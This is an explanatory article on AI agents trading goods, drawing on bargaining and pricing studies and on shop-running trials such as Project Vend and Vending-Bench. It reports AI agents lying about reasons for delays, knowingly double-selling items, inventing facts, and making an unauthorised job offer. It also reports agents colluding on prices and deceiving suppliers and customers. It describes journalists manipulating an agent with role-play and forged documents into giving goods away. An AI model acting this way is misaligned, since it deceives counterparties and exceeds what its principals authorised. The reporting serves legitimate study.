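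However, the agents bargained for an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25 for rational bargainers with private information. The extra rounds wasted between 21% and 34% of the two sides' possible shared gain, depending on how much delay reduced it. For a used lens, the main risk of delay is that someone else buys it. Liang and Xu also found that the company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's capability was, so the principal can't assume that a more capable model will get the better price.

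### Sixty-nine colleagues and their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agent bargaining with real people and things they owned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions.

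The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack, a workplace messaging system. Nobody could intervene, and the agents could not consult the people they represented. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People would hand over goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and participants didn't learn which market that was until they had answered a survey.

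In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. One buyer's agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller's agent never tried to charge $100, even though the buyer's agent had revealed its limit before the bargaining began, which suggests that bargaining in this market was not aggressive. In another of the four markets, where Haiku represented the seller, the same person bought the same bike for $38.

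Anthropic compared the models using the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Items sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus rather than Haiku was the seller's agent, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer's agent. Each gap is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price gaps may somewhat overstate Opus's advantage in haggling, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

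A reseller with a weaker agent faces both of these gaps on every item, once when buying and once when selling, while an ordinary shopper faces only one at a time. If the gaps add up, a reseller using Haiku would have made about $5 less per item than one using Opus, on goods with a median price of $12. This is a rough guess, because nobody in Project Deal was trying to resell anything, but it shows why the choice of model could decide whether small-scale arbitrage makes any money.

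The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. People also bought different things in each market, and whether they liked the items probably mattered more to them than a difference of $2.50. Most shoppers would also struggle to notice weak bargaining, because they see only the deal their own agent made. A reseller has a better chance, since it would show up in the accounts.

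Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining effect was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one participant asked for a down-on-his-luck cowboy and got one in every message. But people chose their own instructions, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. Liang and Xu also describe the prompt as a strategic lever.

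One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly from a short interview, but it didn't know what he owned and had no way to ask. This seems to be a clear case of overreach, and a single request for confirmation would have prevented it. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and falsely blamed it on moving into a new home. Neither mistake did much harm among colleagues, but if a seller's agent invented details about a lens, the seller would have to deal with the complaint.

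Most of the volunteers in Project Deal said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They worked for Anthropic, which makes the model, and had chosen to let it trade for them. They were also trading with coworkers, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Project Deal therefore shows that agents can complete this kind of trade between cooperative people, but it gives little evidence of how they would fare against strangers trying to exploit them.

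### When every agent both buys and sells

A completed deal may still be bad for the principal or the other side. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) study what they call delegation safety, meaning whether an agent keeps to its user's limits and avoids risking money, privacy or reputation. They built a simulated second-hand marketplace that records who owns each item, what condition it is in and who it has been promised to, so they could compare the agents' claims with the facts.

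Each market had 100 agents with invented personalities and inventories drawn from real eBay listings. Every agent had things to sell, with a minimum price, and something to buy, with a maximum price. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, one with agents running on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini. They then copied each market as it stood on day 30, put a model they wanted to test in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran the copy for another week. They tested the same three models this way, along with GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B.

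The tested agents worked under one of three sets of instructions. The ordinary version told them to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. The second added deadlines, including three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. The third told them to exploit other traders, for example by listing things they didn't own, but kept the honesty rules. The table totals the five models' failures across all three markets, including attempts that the software blocked.

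| Attempted failure | Ordinary instructions | Deadlines | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
| Listing an item the seller did not have | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 202 | 284 |
| Exposing or requesting personal details, or moving off the platform | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
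| Making unsupported claims about reputation | 26 | 40 | 37 |

In the same three conditions, the tested agents took part in 1,457, 1,921 and 1,635 agreed deals. Privacy failures were the most common, but more than a third of those under ordinary instructions were photos that an agent sent without choosing a privacy setting. Agents rarely lied about an item's condition unless the instructions called for it.

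Promising the same item twice was probably the costliest failure for a seller under ordinary instructions. In 15.4% of the deals the tested agents made as sellers, both sides confirmed the sale although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. The rate ranged from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 19.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of these 141 sales, 126 involved an item the seller had already sold.

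One GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to someone else as a backup. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that this could become a double sale and called it "problematic", but it confirmed both sales anyway. Another seller, run by GPT-5.4-mini, had three accepted offers for a charger it had already sold, and it made counteroffers to three more people.

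The marketplace's design contributes to this, because accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item. The agent could see its accepted offers and planned meetings, but no single field marked the item as promised. Real marketplaces where people arrange sales by message can work the same way. The lens agent would face a similar problem if it advertised a lens on two sites. Software that withdrew the other listing once an offer was accepted would solve most of it.

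Every tested model attempted more double promises under deadlines. The total rose by about half, while the number of deals the tested agents made as sellers rose by only 18%, so extra deals don't fully explain the increase. However, the share of those deals completed with an unavailable or overstated item was 13.8%, slightly below the ordinary rate. The deadlines also did little to help agents meet their targets. Only 12% met both, compared with 7% of agents that weren't told about them.

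The models differed most when instructed to exploit others. GPT-5.4 attempted to overstate an item's condition 677 times, compared with twice under ordinary instructions, and 55.5% of its deals as a seller ended in a confirmed sale of an unavailable or overstated item. GPT-5.5 made only three attempts to overstate a condition. GPT-5.4-mini listed 22 items it didn't have, the same number as under ordinary instructions, and its recorded reasoning never mentioned who owned them. These listings were probably careless, and instructing the model to be honest may not prevent them.

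Cheating seemed to raise average simulated earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly through sales of things the sellers had never held. But this depended on a weakness in the simulation, where a buyer who inspected an item usually saw the condition given in the listing, even if the item was worse or didn't exist. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that anyone who inspected would have spotted the problem and refused to buy, earnings were nearly equal under the two sets of instructions, at $17.65 for the ordinary ones and $18.18 for the hostile ones. Even the original difference is no longer statistically significant if the calculation includes a few items with improbably high recorded costs.

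The same weakness affects the 15.4% figure. In 137 of the 141 sales behind it, the buyer had inspected the item before confirming. A real person who went to collect a tablet that someone else had already taken home would notice and refuse to pay. The seller's principal would lose the sale and probably get a bad rating, but the buyer would usually keep the money. So the figure is better read as the share of deals in which the seller couldn't deliver what it had promised than as an estimate of how often buyers would lose money.

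Every agent in *BazaarBench* both buys and sells, but none was instructed to buy items for resale. The simulator does allow resale. It keeps an item's original condition on record when the item changes hands, and uses the price an agent paid to calculate its profit on a later sale. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many items agents resold. The closest they come to measuring resale is a count of 61 listings, across all the runs, that sellers posted before they had received a matching item.

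## The arithmetic of buying to resell

Before it buys a lens to resell, an agent has to estimate what the lens will fetch and how likely it is to sell. The expected profit, meaning the average result over many similar purchases, is

E = qN + (1 − q)C − B − K

Here q is the chance that the lens sells at the planned price in the time available. N is what that sale brings in after the marketplace's fee and postage. If the lens doesn't sell in time, the agent cuts the price until someone buys it, and C is what this clearance sale brings in after the same deductions. B is the purchase price, including delivery. K covers all other costs, such as running the model and paying someone to pack the parcel.

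In an invented example, an agent buys a lens for $80 and lists it for $130. The marketplace charges 13% and postage costs $12. The lens has a 70% chance of selling at $130, and if it doesn't, the agent clears it at $60. After the fee and postage, a sale at $130 brings in $101.10, a gain of $21.10, and a clearance sale brings in $40.20, a loss of $39.80. If K is zero, the expected profit is 0.7 × $21.10 − 0.3 × $39.80, or $2.83.

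The $50 price gap has shrunk to less than $3, so a small error in the estimates can turn the profit into a loss. If the true resale price is $117, 10% less than the agent thought, the expected result is a loss of $5.09. The agent breaks even only if the lens can fetch about $125, or if the chance of selling it at $130 is at least 65%. If a person also spends half an hour inspecting, packing and posting the lens, that labour costs $7.50 at $15 an hour.

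The formula also gives the agent's reservation price, which is the most it can pay without expecting a loss. On the original estimates, this is $82.83. Reselling a lens for $120 brings in only $92.40, so paying $100 for it would lose money even if the sale were certain.

### Returns, disputes and deadlines

Some buyers send the lens back, and a few get a refund without returning it. If r is the share of sales that end in a return and d the share that end in a refund with no lens coming back, N in the formula becomes

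(1 − r − d)N + rX + dY

where X and Y are what the agent is left with in those two cases. Suppose the marketplace refunds its fee, and the agent pays postage both ways on a return and then clears the lens. X is then $16.20. If 5% of buyers return the lens, the expected profit of $2.83 becomes a loss of 14 cents. When a buyer keeps both the lens and the money, the agent has also lost the $12 it spent on postage, so Y is −$12. One such dispute in every hundred sales costs another 79 cents per lens purchased.

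The chance of a sale also depends on how long the lens is listed. Suppose the 70% chance applies to a full 30-day listing, and an unsold lens has the same chance of selling each day. With 15 days left, the chance of a sale is about 45%, and the expected loss is about $12. The agent breaks even on average only if it can list the lens for about 26 days, so with a 30-day deadline it would have to finish buying within the first four days, even if delivery were instant. An agent that sells a lens on day 12 and immediately buys another at the same price should expect to lose money on the second, unless the principal lets it keep unsold stock after day 30.

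### What a real marketplace charges

The 13% fee in the example is slightly too low for an occasional seller on eBay. According to *Final value fee changes*, eBay's Canadian site raised the fee in most categories from 13.25% to 13.6% in March 2025 for sellers without a paid shop subscription. eBay's *Fees & financials* says sellers also pay $0.40 on each order over $10 but no separate fee for payment processing.

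The amount on which eBay charges its percentage matters more than the percentage itself. ChannelX's *eBay.com final value fees increase 0.35%* (2025) explains that eBay applies the percentage to the item price, postage and taxes together. If the buyer of the $130 lens also pays 8% sales tax, eBay charges the fee on $140.40, and the seller pays $19.49 instead of the $16.90 in the example. The same terms lower the expected profit on the clearance sale from $2.83 to 59 cents.

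Sellers with a subscription pay 9.35% in most camera categories, which would raise the expected profit to $5.59 before the cost of the subscription. An agent with $500 can buy six lenses at $80, so the subscription would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $30 a month. Fees also differ between categories. On the Canadian schedule, sellers without a subscription pay 15.3% on books and 6.7% on guitars. An agent that ranks bargains by price gap alone will overrate categories with high fees, although a guitar also costs more to post.

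Fees also change. Value Added Resource's *More Fees, Less Margin* reported further increases for the UK and Germany in January 2026. In the lens example, an increase of 0.35 percentage points would cost the agent about 38 cents per lens, or 13% of its expected profit, so it needs to use the fee schedule that will apply when it expects to sell.

### Why the best-looking bargains disappoint

An agent that picks the largest price gaps will tend to make errors like the one in the $117 case. Suppose hundreds of lenses are on sale at $80, and the agent's estimates of their resale prices are too high as often as they are too low. If it bought lenses at random, the errors would roughly cancel out. But it buys the lenses with the highest estimates, which include both valuable lenses and lenses whose value it has overestimated.

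If both the true resale prices and the agent's errors follow a bell curve, the size of this effect is easy to calculate:

expected resale price = typical price + w × (estimate − typical price)

The weight w is V / (V + M), where V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true resale prices and M is the variance of the errors. Suppose these lenses typically resell for $104 and the errors vary as much as the true prices do, so w is one half. A lens the agent estimates at $130 will then resell for $117 on average. The agent would lose money on such lenses even though its estimates were unbiased, and a principal who checked the estimates on a random sample of listings would find nothing wrong. Economists call a version of this problem the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has overestimated the item most.

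Searching more listings finds better lenses, but it also increases the overestimate in the highest-ranked ones. The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the typical price, and it can work out how far by comparing its past predictions with the prices it got. However, those records cover only the lenses it bought, so they contain many overestimates and leave out the lenses it wrongly rejected.

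A low price is also a warning of hidden faults, because the seller usually knows more about the lens than the agent does. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 lenses have a fault that the photographs don't show. Half the owners of faulty lenses ask $80 to get rid of them, while only 5% of the other owners ask so little, perhaps because they are in a hurry or don't know what the lens is worth. The agent would find 50 faulty lenses and 95 sound ones at $80, so about a third of the apparent bargains would be faulty, compared with 5% of all the lenses.

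The same reasoning applies to counterfeits, since $80 may be a good price for someone who made a copy cheaply but a poor one for the owner of a genuine $130 lens. It also applies to mistakes. If a seller lists an old lens under the name of its more expensive successor, an agent that looks up the name will see a large price gap. Other buyers make the remaining selection worse, because they buy the sound bargains quickly and pass over the faulty ones after asking questions. When a listing is unusually cheap and an agent can't find out why, it should therefore lower its estimate of the resale price and raise its estimate of the return rate.

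### How well language models set prices

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Visa, tests whether language models can set profitable prices. Its simulated market, Bazaar, is a different project from *BazaarBench*. A language model plays a merchant that competes with three simple programs for 24 simulated customers. In each of about 80 rounds, every merchant offers each customer a version of a product at a price, without seeing the rival offers. The customer picks the offer with the largest difference between its value to them and its price.

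The model is given its own costs but not what the customers value. After each auction, it receives the winning merchant, product and price. It cannot bid below cost, so unlike the lens agent it can't lose money on a sale. Each rival program has a cost advantage in one product feature. The rivals raise their margins after winning a customer and lower them after losing one.

For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, a learning method published in 1933. It estimates how well each option works and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. At each step it draws a random value from each option's plausible range and chooses the option with the highest value. It therefore experiments a lot at first and less as it learns. The table gives the averages for this method and some of the language models.

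| Merchant | Total profit | Auctions won | Profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default settings | $2,769 | 67.8% | $2.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default settings | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, default settings | $1,001 | 55.1% | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.4, default settings | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

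Thompson sampling earned more than six of the language models did at their default settings, even though it received only whether it had won or lost, while the models also received the winning offer. The best result was $2,976, from Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, which was 32% of what a merchant could have earned by knowing each customer's preferences and the rivals' offers.

Profit per win explained the differences in total profit better than the share of auctions won. Gemini 3.1 Pro won more often than Opus 4.6 but charged too little. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 win more than twice as many auctions, but the profit it missed by underpricing those wins rose from $3,054 to $5,058. A reseller who judges an agent by how quickly it sells could overlook the same problem, since an agent can sell almost anything quickly if it asks too little.

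Running the models also costs money, which belongs under K in the formula. One full run cost $890 with Opus 4.6 and $186 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Subtracting these costs from the simulated profits would leave Gemini ahead, with about $2,430 against $1,880. The scale of the profits is artificial, so this doesn't predict which model would earn more in a real shop. But it shows that the model that sets prices best may not be the most profitable to use, especially on items that earn only a few dollars.

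Partway through the game, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3, which had improved fastest before the change, ended up winning about 19 percentage points less often among these customers. The models noticed within a few rounds that they were losing, but those that failed to recover settled on one new explanation and only adjusted its details. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully on average. A resale agent would face a similar problem if it kept pricing an old lens from last month's sales after a new camera had made the lens less desirable.

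All the customers in Bazaar are synthetic, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. The merchants also hold no stock and deal with the same customers repeatedly, whereas a reseller has to pay for each lens before knowing whether anyone wants it and may never meet the same buyer twice.

### How well they buy

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Harvard, tests models on buying as well as pricing. In its hardest buying task, the model has a fixed budget and a menu of 100 deals, some with bulk minimums or upfront charges. It doesn't know how useful the 100 products are, and has to work this out by proposing purchase plans and seeing how each one scores. It gets 100 attempts, and its final score compares its best plan with the best possible one. Of the eight models tested, released between May 2024 and November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best,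 scoring 99.6% and finding the optimal plan in eight of 12 cases.

In the pricing task, the model sets prices for up to ten products while demand drifts steadily or moves in cycles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was again the best. In 10 of the 12 easiest cases, which had only one product, it identified the pattern and adjusted its price in advance, while GPT-5 adapted much less well. Scores on the hardest versions rose with model release date, by about 41 percentage points a year for buying but only 18 for pricing.

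Fish and colleagues point out that in industries with thin margins, an agent may be worth using only if it consistently scores above 90% or 95%. The lens example supports this, since a 10% lower resale price was enough to turn the expected profit into a loss, and a buying score of 90% means getting 10% less value for the same budget.

The tests also penalize mistakes less than a marketplace does. The buying score counts only the best of 100 plans, and the pricing score counts only the last 50 of 100 rounds, so a model can experiment early on without penalty. The lens agent loses money on every bad purchase. It may also have only one copy of a particular lens, so anything it learns from the sale comes too late to change the price.

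*EconEvals* also examines how models choose between money now and more money later. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the least patient model tested, requiring the most extra money to wait. Although it was the best buyer and price setter in these tests, it might clear a lens too early if it showed the same impatience in resale. Fish and colleagues treat the scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open how well they carry over to other situations. A principal could avoid relying on the model's patience by setting the clearance date and minimum price in advance.

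### When many agents chase the same gaps

The calculation so far takes prices as given, but they would change if many people used such agents. Shahidi and colleagues approach this through the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 work on transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. If agents can do this work cheaply, even a lens that earns $3 may be worth buying.

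Competition between agents would then push up the purchase price, and in the example an increase of $3 is enough to eliminate the expected profit. Each lens the agents bought would also add to the supply on the more expensive marketplace, lowering the resale price or making a sale less likely. Owners who would otherwise have sold their lenses too cheaply and buyers on the more expensive marketplace would both gain from this competition.

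Even perfect competition between agents would not make the two prices equal, because easier search doesn't reduce the fee, the postage or the risk that nobody wants the lens. In the example, buying stops being worthwhile at $82.83, so a gap of about $47 could remain. Shahidi and colleagues call it an open question whether agents will reduce price differences in general. The internet largely failed to eliminate them, although many economists expected it to by making prices easy to compare. When products differ, easier search can help people find the one that suits them best, and sellers can then charge more for it. Sellers also found ways to make comparison harder. Used lenses differ in age, condition and accessories, so both arguments seem to apply to them.

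If many resellers use the same model, its mistakes could affect the whole market. Independent agents will estimate a lens's value differently, although the one with the highest estimate is still likely to win it. Agents that share a model may all overestimate the same lens and bid up its price, even though none of them has better information. They could also be left with the same stock, and if they cleared it at the same time, the $60 clearance price in the example would be too high.

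Reselling works differently when the seller has deliberately set a price below what some people would pay, as often happens with concert tickets and limited-edition trainers. Buying faster doesn't create more tickets, and the reseller takes a discount that the seller meant for ordinary customers. This is one reason some countries restrict ticket-buying bots by law. One can argue that resale gives tickets to the people willing to pay the most and helps those who couldn't be online when the sale opened, but it does little for people who were online and lost to a faster program.

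Sellers usually protect scarce goods by limiting how many each customer can buy, which works only if they can tell customers apart. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents will make it harder to detect one person operating many accounts, and that someone whose account is banned can open another. They discuss systems that prove an account belongs to a unique person, but these need widespread adoption to work well. Such a system would enforce a limit of two tickets per person, but a thousand people could still each tell an agent to buy two and resell them.

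Offers that take little effort to make can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, where tools that make applying easier have left employers with far more applications to sort through. A person selling a lens could similarly receive dozens of low offers from agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect marketplaces to respond to fake listings and fraudulent payments with charges or limits, and marketplaces could do the same for offers. If a marketplace charged 15 cents per offer and the agent made 20 offers for every lens it bought, the charges would come to $3 per lens, more than the expected profit in the example.

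### The missing real-money record

None of these studies followed a language-model agent as it bought goods and resold them for real money. Project Deal used real money but involved no reselling, and *BazaarBench* was a simulation. Agents have run small shops with real money, but a shop that orders new stock from suppliers avoids much of the difficulty of valuing used goods. Companies that sell resale software publish success stories, but these are poor evidence because the companies can choose which trades to publicise.

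A reliable record would include every purchase, along with unsold items, refunds, fees, model costs and hours of human work. It would also have to cover many purchases. With the original numbers in the lens example, and assuming that sales are independent, an agent that bought six lenses would have about a one in four chance of losing money overall. Distinguishing an average profit of $2.83 from luck with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 purchases.

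## What happened when agents ran shops

In the closest tests of a resale agent so far, an agent ran a small shop for weeks, buying stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. The evidence comes from a narrow group, because the start-up Andon Labs, which builds tests of AI agents, took part in every trial described here, and all the real shops used Anthropic's Claude models.

### Project Vend's first month

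In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit on products bought from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The excerpt has a placeholder instead of the starting balance. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

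Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without revealing this to Claudius. Claudius's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, so Claudius never had to deal with a dishonest supplier.

The shop lost money anyway. Its steepest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, bought many and priced them below what it had paid. It set the selling price itself, so a simple program that compared price with cost could have prevented this loss.

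Customers also persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes and to apply them to prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the US, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

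Other losses could have come from facts Claudius made up. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that didn't exist. At the end of March it said it had discussed restocking with someone at Andon Labs who didn't exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode or how Claudius recovered.

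Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual products, and it refused orders for sensitive items. Anthropic blamed most of Claudius's mistakes on poor tools and instructions, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. The second explanation matters for any agent that sells, because some buyers will ask it for lower prices.

### Better tools and an AI manager

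Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the experiment's second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

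The business did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. But Anthropic acknowledged that Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a new request. Previously, it had often quoted a low price and an optimistic date. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. A lens agent could follow a similar procedure, such as looking up recent sales before making an offer.

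Adding a manager was less successful. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets for Claudius, which needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The fall in discounts overstates what the manager saved, because a refund gives up all of a sale's revenue and a discount only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour. Both agents used the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that one copy of a model can supervise another's spending.

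A third agent, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, did more good. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Its employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, which may account for some of the improvement.

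Claudius and Seymour still agreed to things that a human shopkeeper would probably have questioned. A product engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was higher, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was lower. At $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140 without selling any onions. The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures, and the agents dropped it only after another employee told them so.

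When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. A list of approved suppliers or a limit on purchases would not have caught this offer, because the agent was promising money rather than spending it. Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below their market value, which would have let them resell the bars at a profit.

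### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders test the setups from both phases. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the three weeks Claudius ran a machine in the paper's newsroom, starting with a balance of $1,000. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touchscreen for payment and no locks or sensors. The reporter Joanna Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the inventory.

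The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, also needed Stern's approval for every purchase. At first Claudius was strict and refused to order PlayStations, cigarettes or underwear. Then the Journal opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Another journalist cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging for goods, and it cut all its prices to zero. Around the same time it bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

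By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The Journal returned the PlayStation, which may be why its headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. A person was approving purchases throughout, so approval alone didn't prevent the loss. But Stern was testing the machine with other people's money, and an owner would presumably have refused the PlayStation.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 without approval, and had Seymour Cash as its manager. For a while it rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged documents, including purported minutes of a board meeting suspending Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius told Seymour that this looked like fraud, and Seymour asked a board member for confirmation. After more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the documents, and everything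 became free again.

The $80 limit couldn't prevent this because it applied to Claudius's purchases, and the loss came from its selling prices. The same could happen with the lens agent if its principal worries only about what it pays. It might buy a lens within every limit and then sell it to a persuasive buyer for $5. A minimum selling price enforced by the software would address that.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals and rules as the conversation neared the limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic also told the Journal that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers customers.

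### A simulated year of vending

Before these trials, Andon Labs' two founders tested whether language models could keep doing simple tasks correctly over a long period (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). In *Vending-Bench*, an agent ran a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices, tracking inventory and paying a daily fee. A run involved more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

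Results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Typically the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then sent increasingly irrelevant messages and rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point when the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) filled up. This is some evidence against the explanation given for the newsroom losses, though the newsroom agent also had dozens of people trying to confuse it.

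Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version in which a model's score is its bank balance after a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it adds suppliers that try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that each model starts with $500 and sends or receives 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. The table below shows the top five models in September 2026, with scores averaged over five runs. The last column compares each score with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

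| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 | 14% |

GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500, so the best models no longer have much trouble staying solvent for a simulated year. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because the $63,000 is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not what a person actually earned. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is also much smaller than the stated uncertainty in either score.

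Newer models don't always run shops better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

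Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort. At the highest setting it produced about five times as much reasoning text, so the software had to condense the model's history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model lost information as a result. If so, more reasoning can make an agent worse at a job that lasts for months.

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know that their competitors are AI agents but not which models they are. TechFeed reported that in a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Both leading models had earned much more when they ran a machine without competitors. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest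 option, so agents can easily wipe out each other's profits by cutting prices. The same might happen if many agents reselling lenses pursued the same price gaps.

### Misconduct in pursuit of profit

Some agents avoided that competition by agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal in most countries when real companies do it. Some also deceived suppliers and customers. The model's instructions in Vending-Bench are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and its score depends on nothing else, so the benchmark is a good test of how a model behaves under pressure for profit, but not under ordinary instructions.

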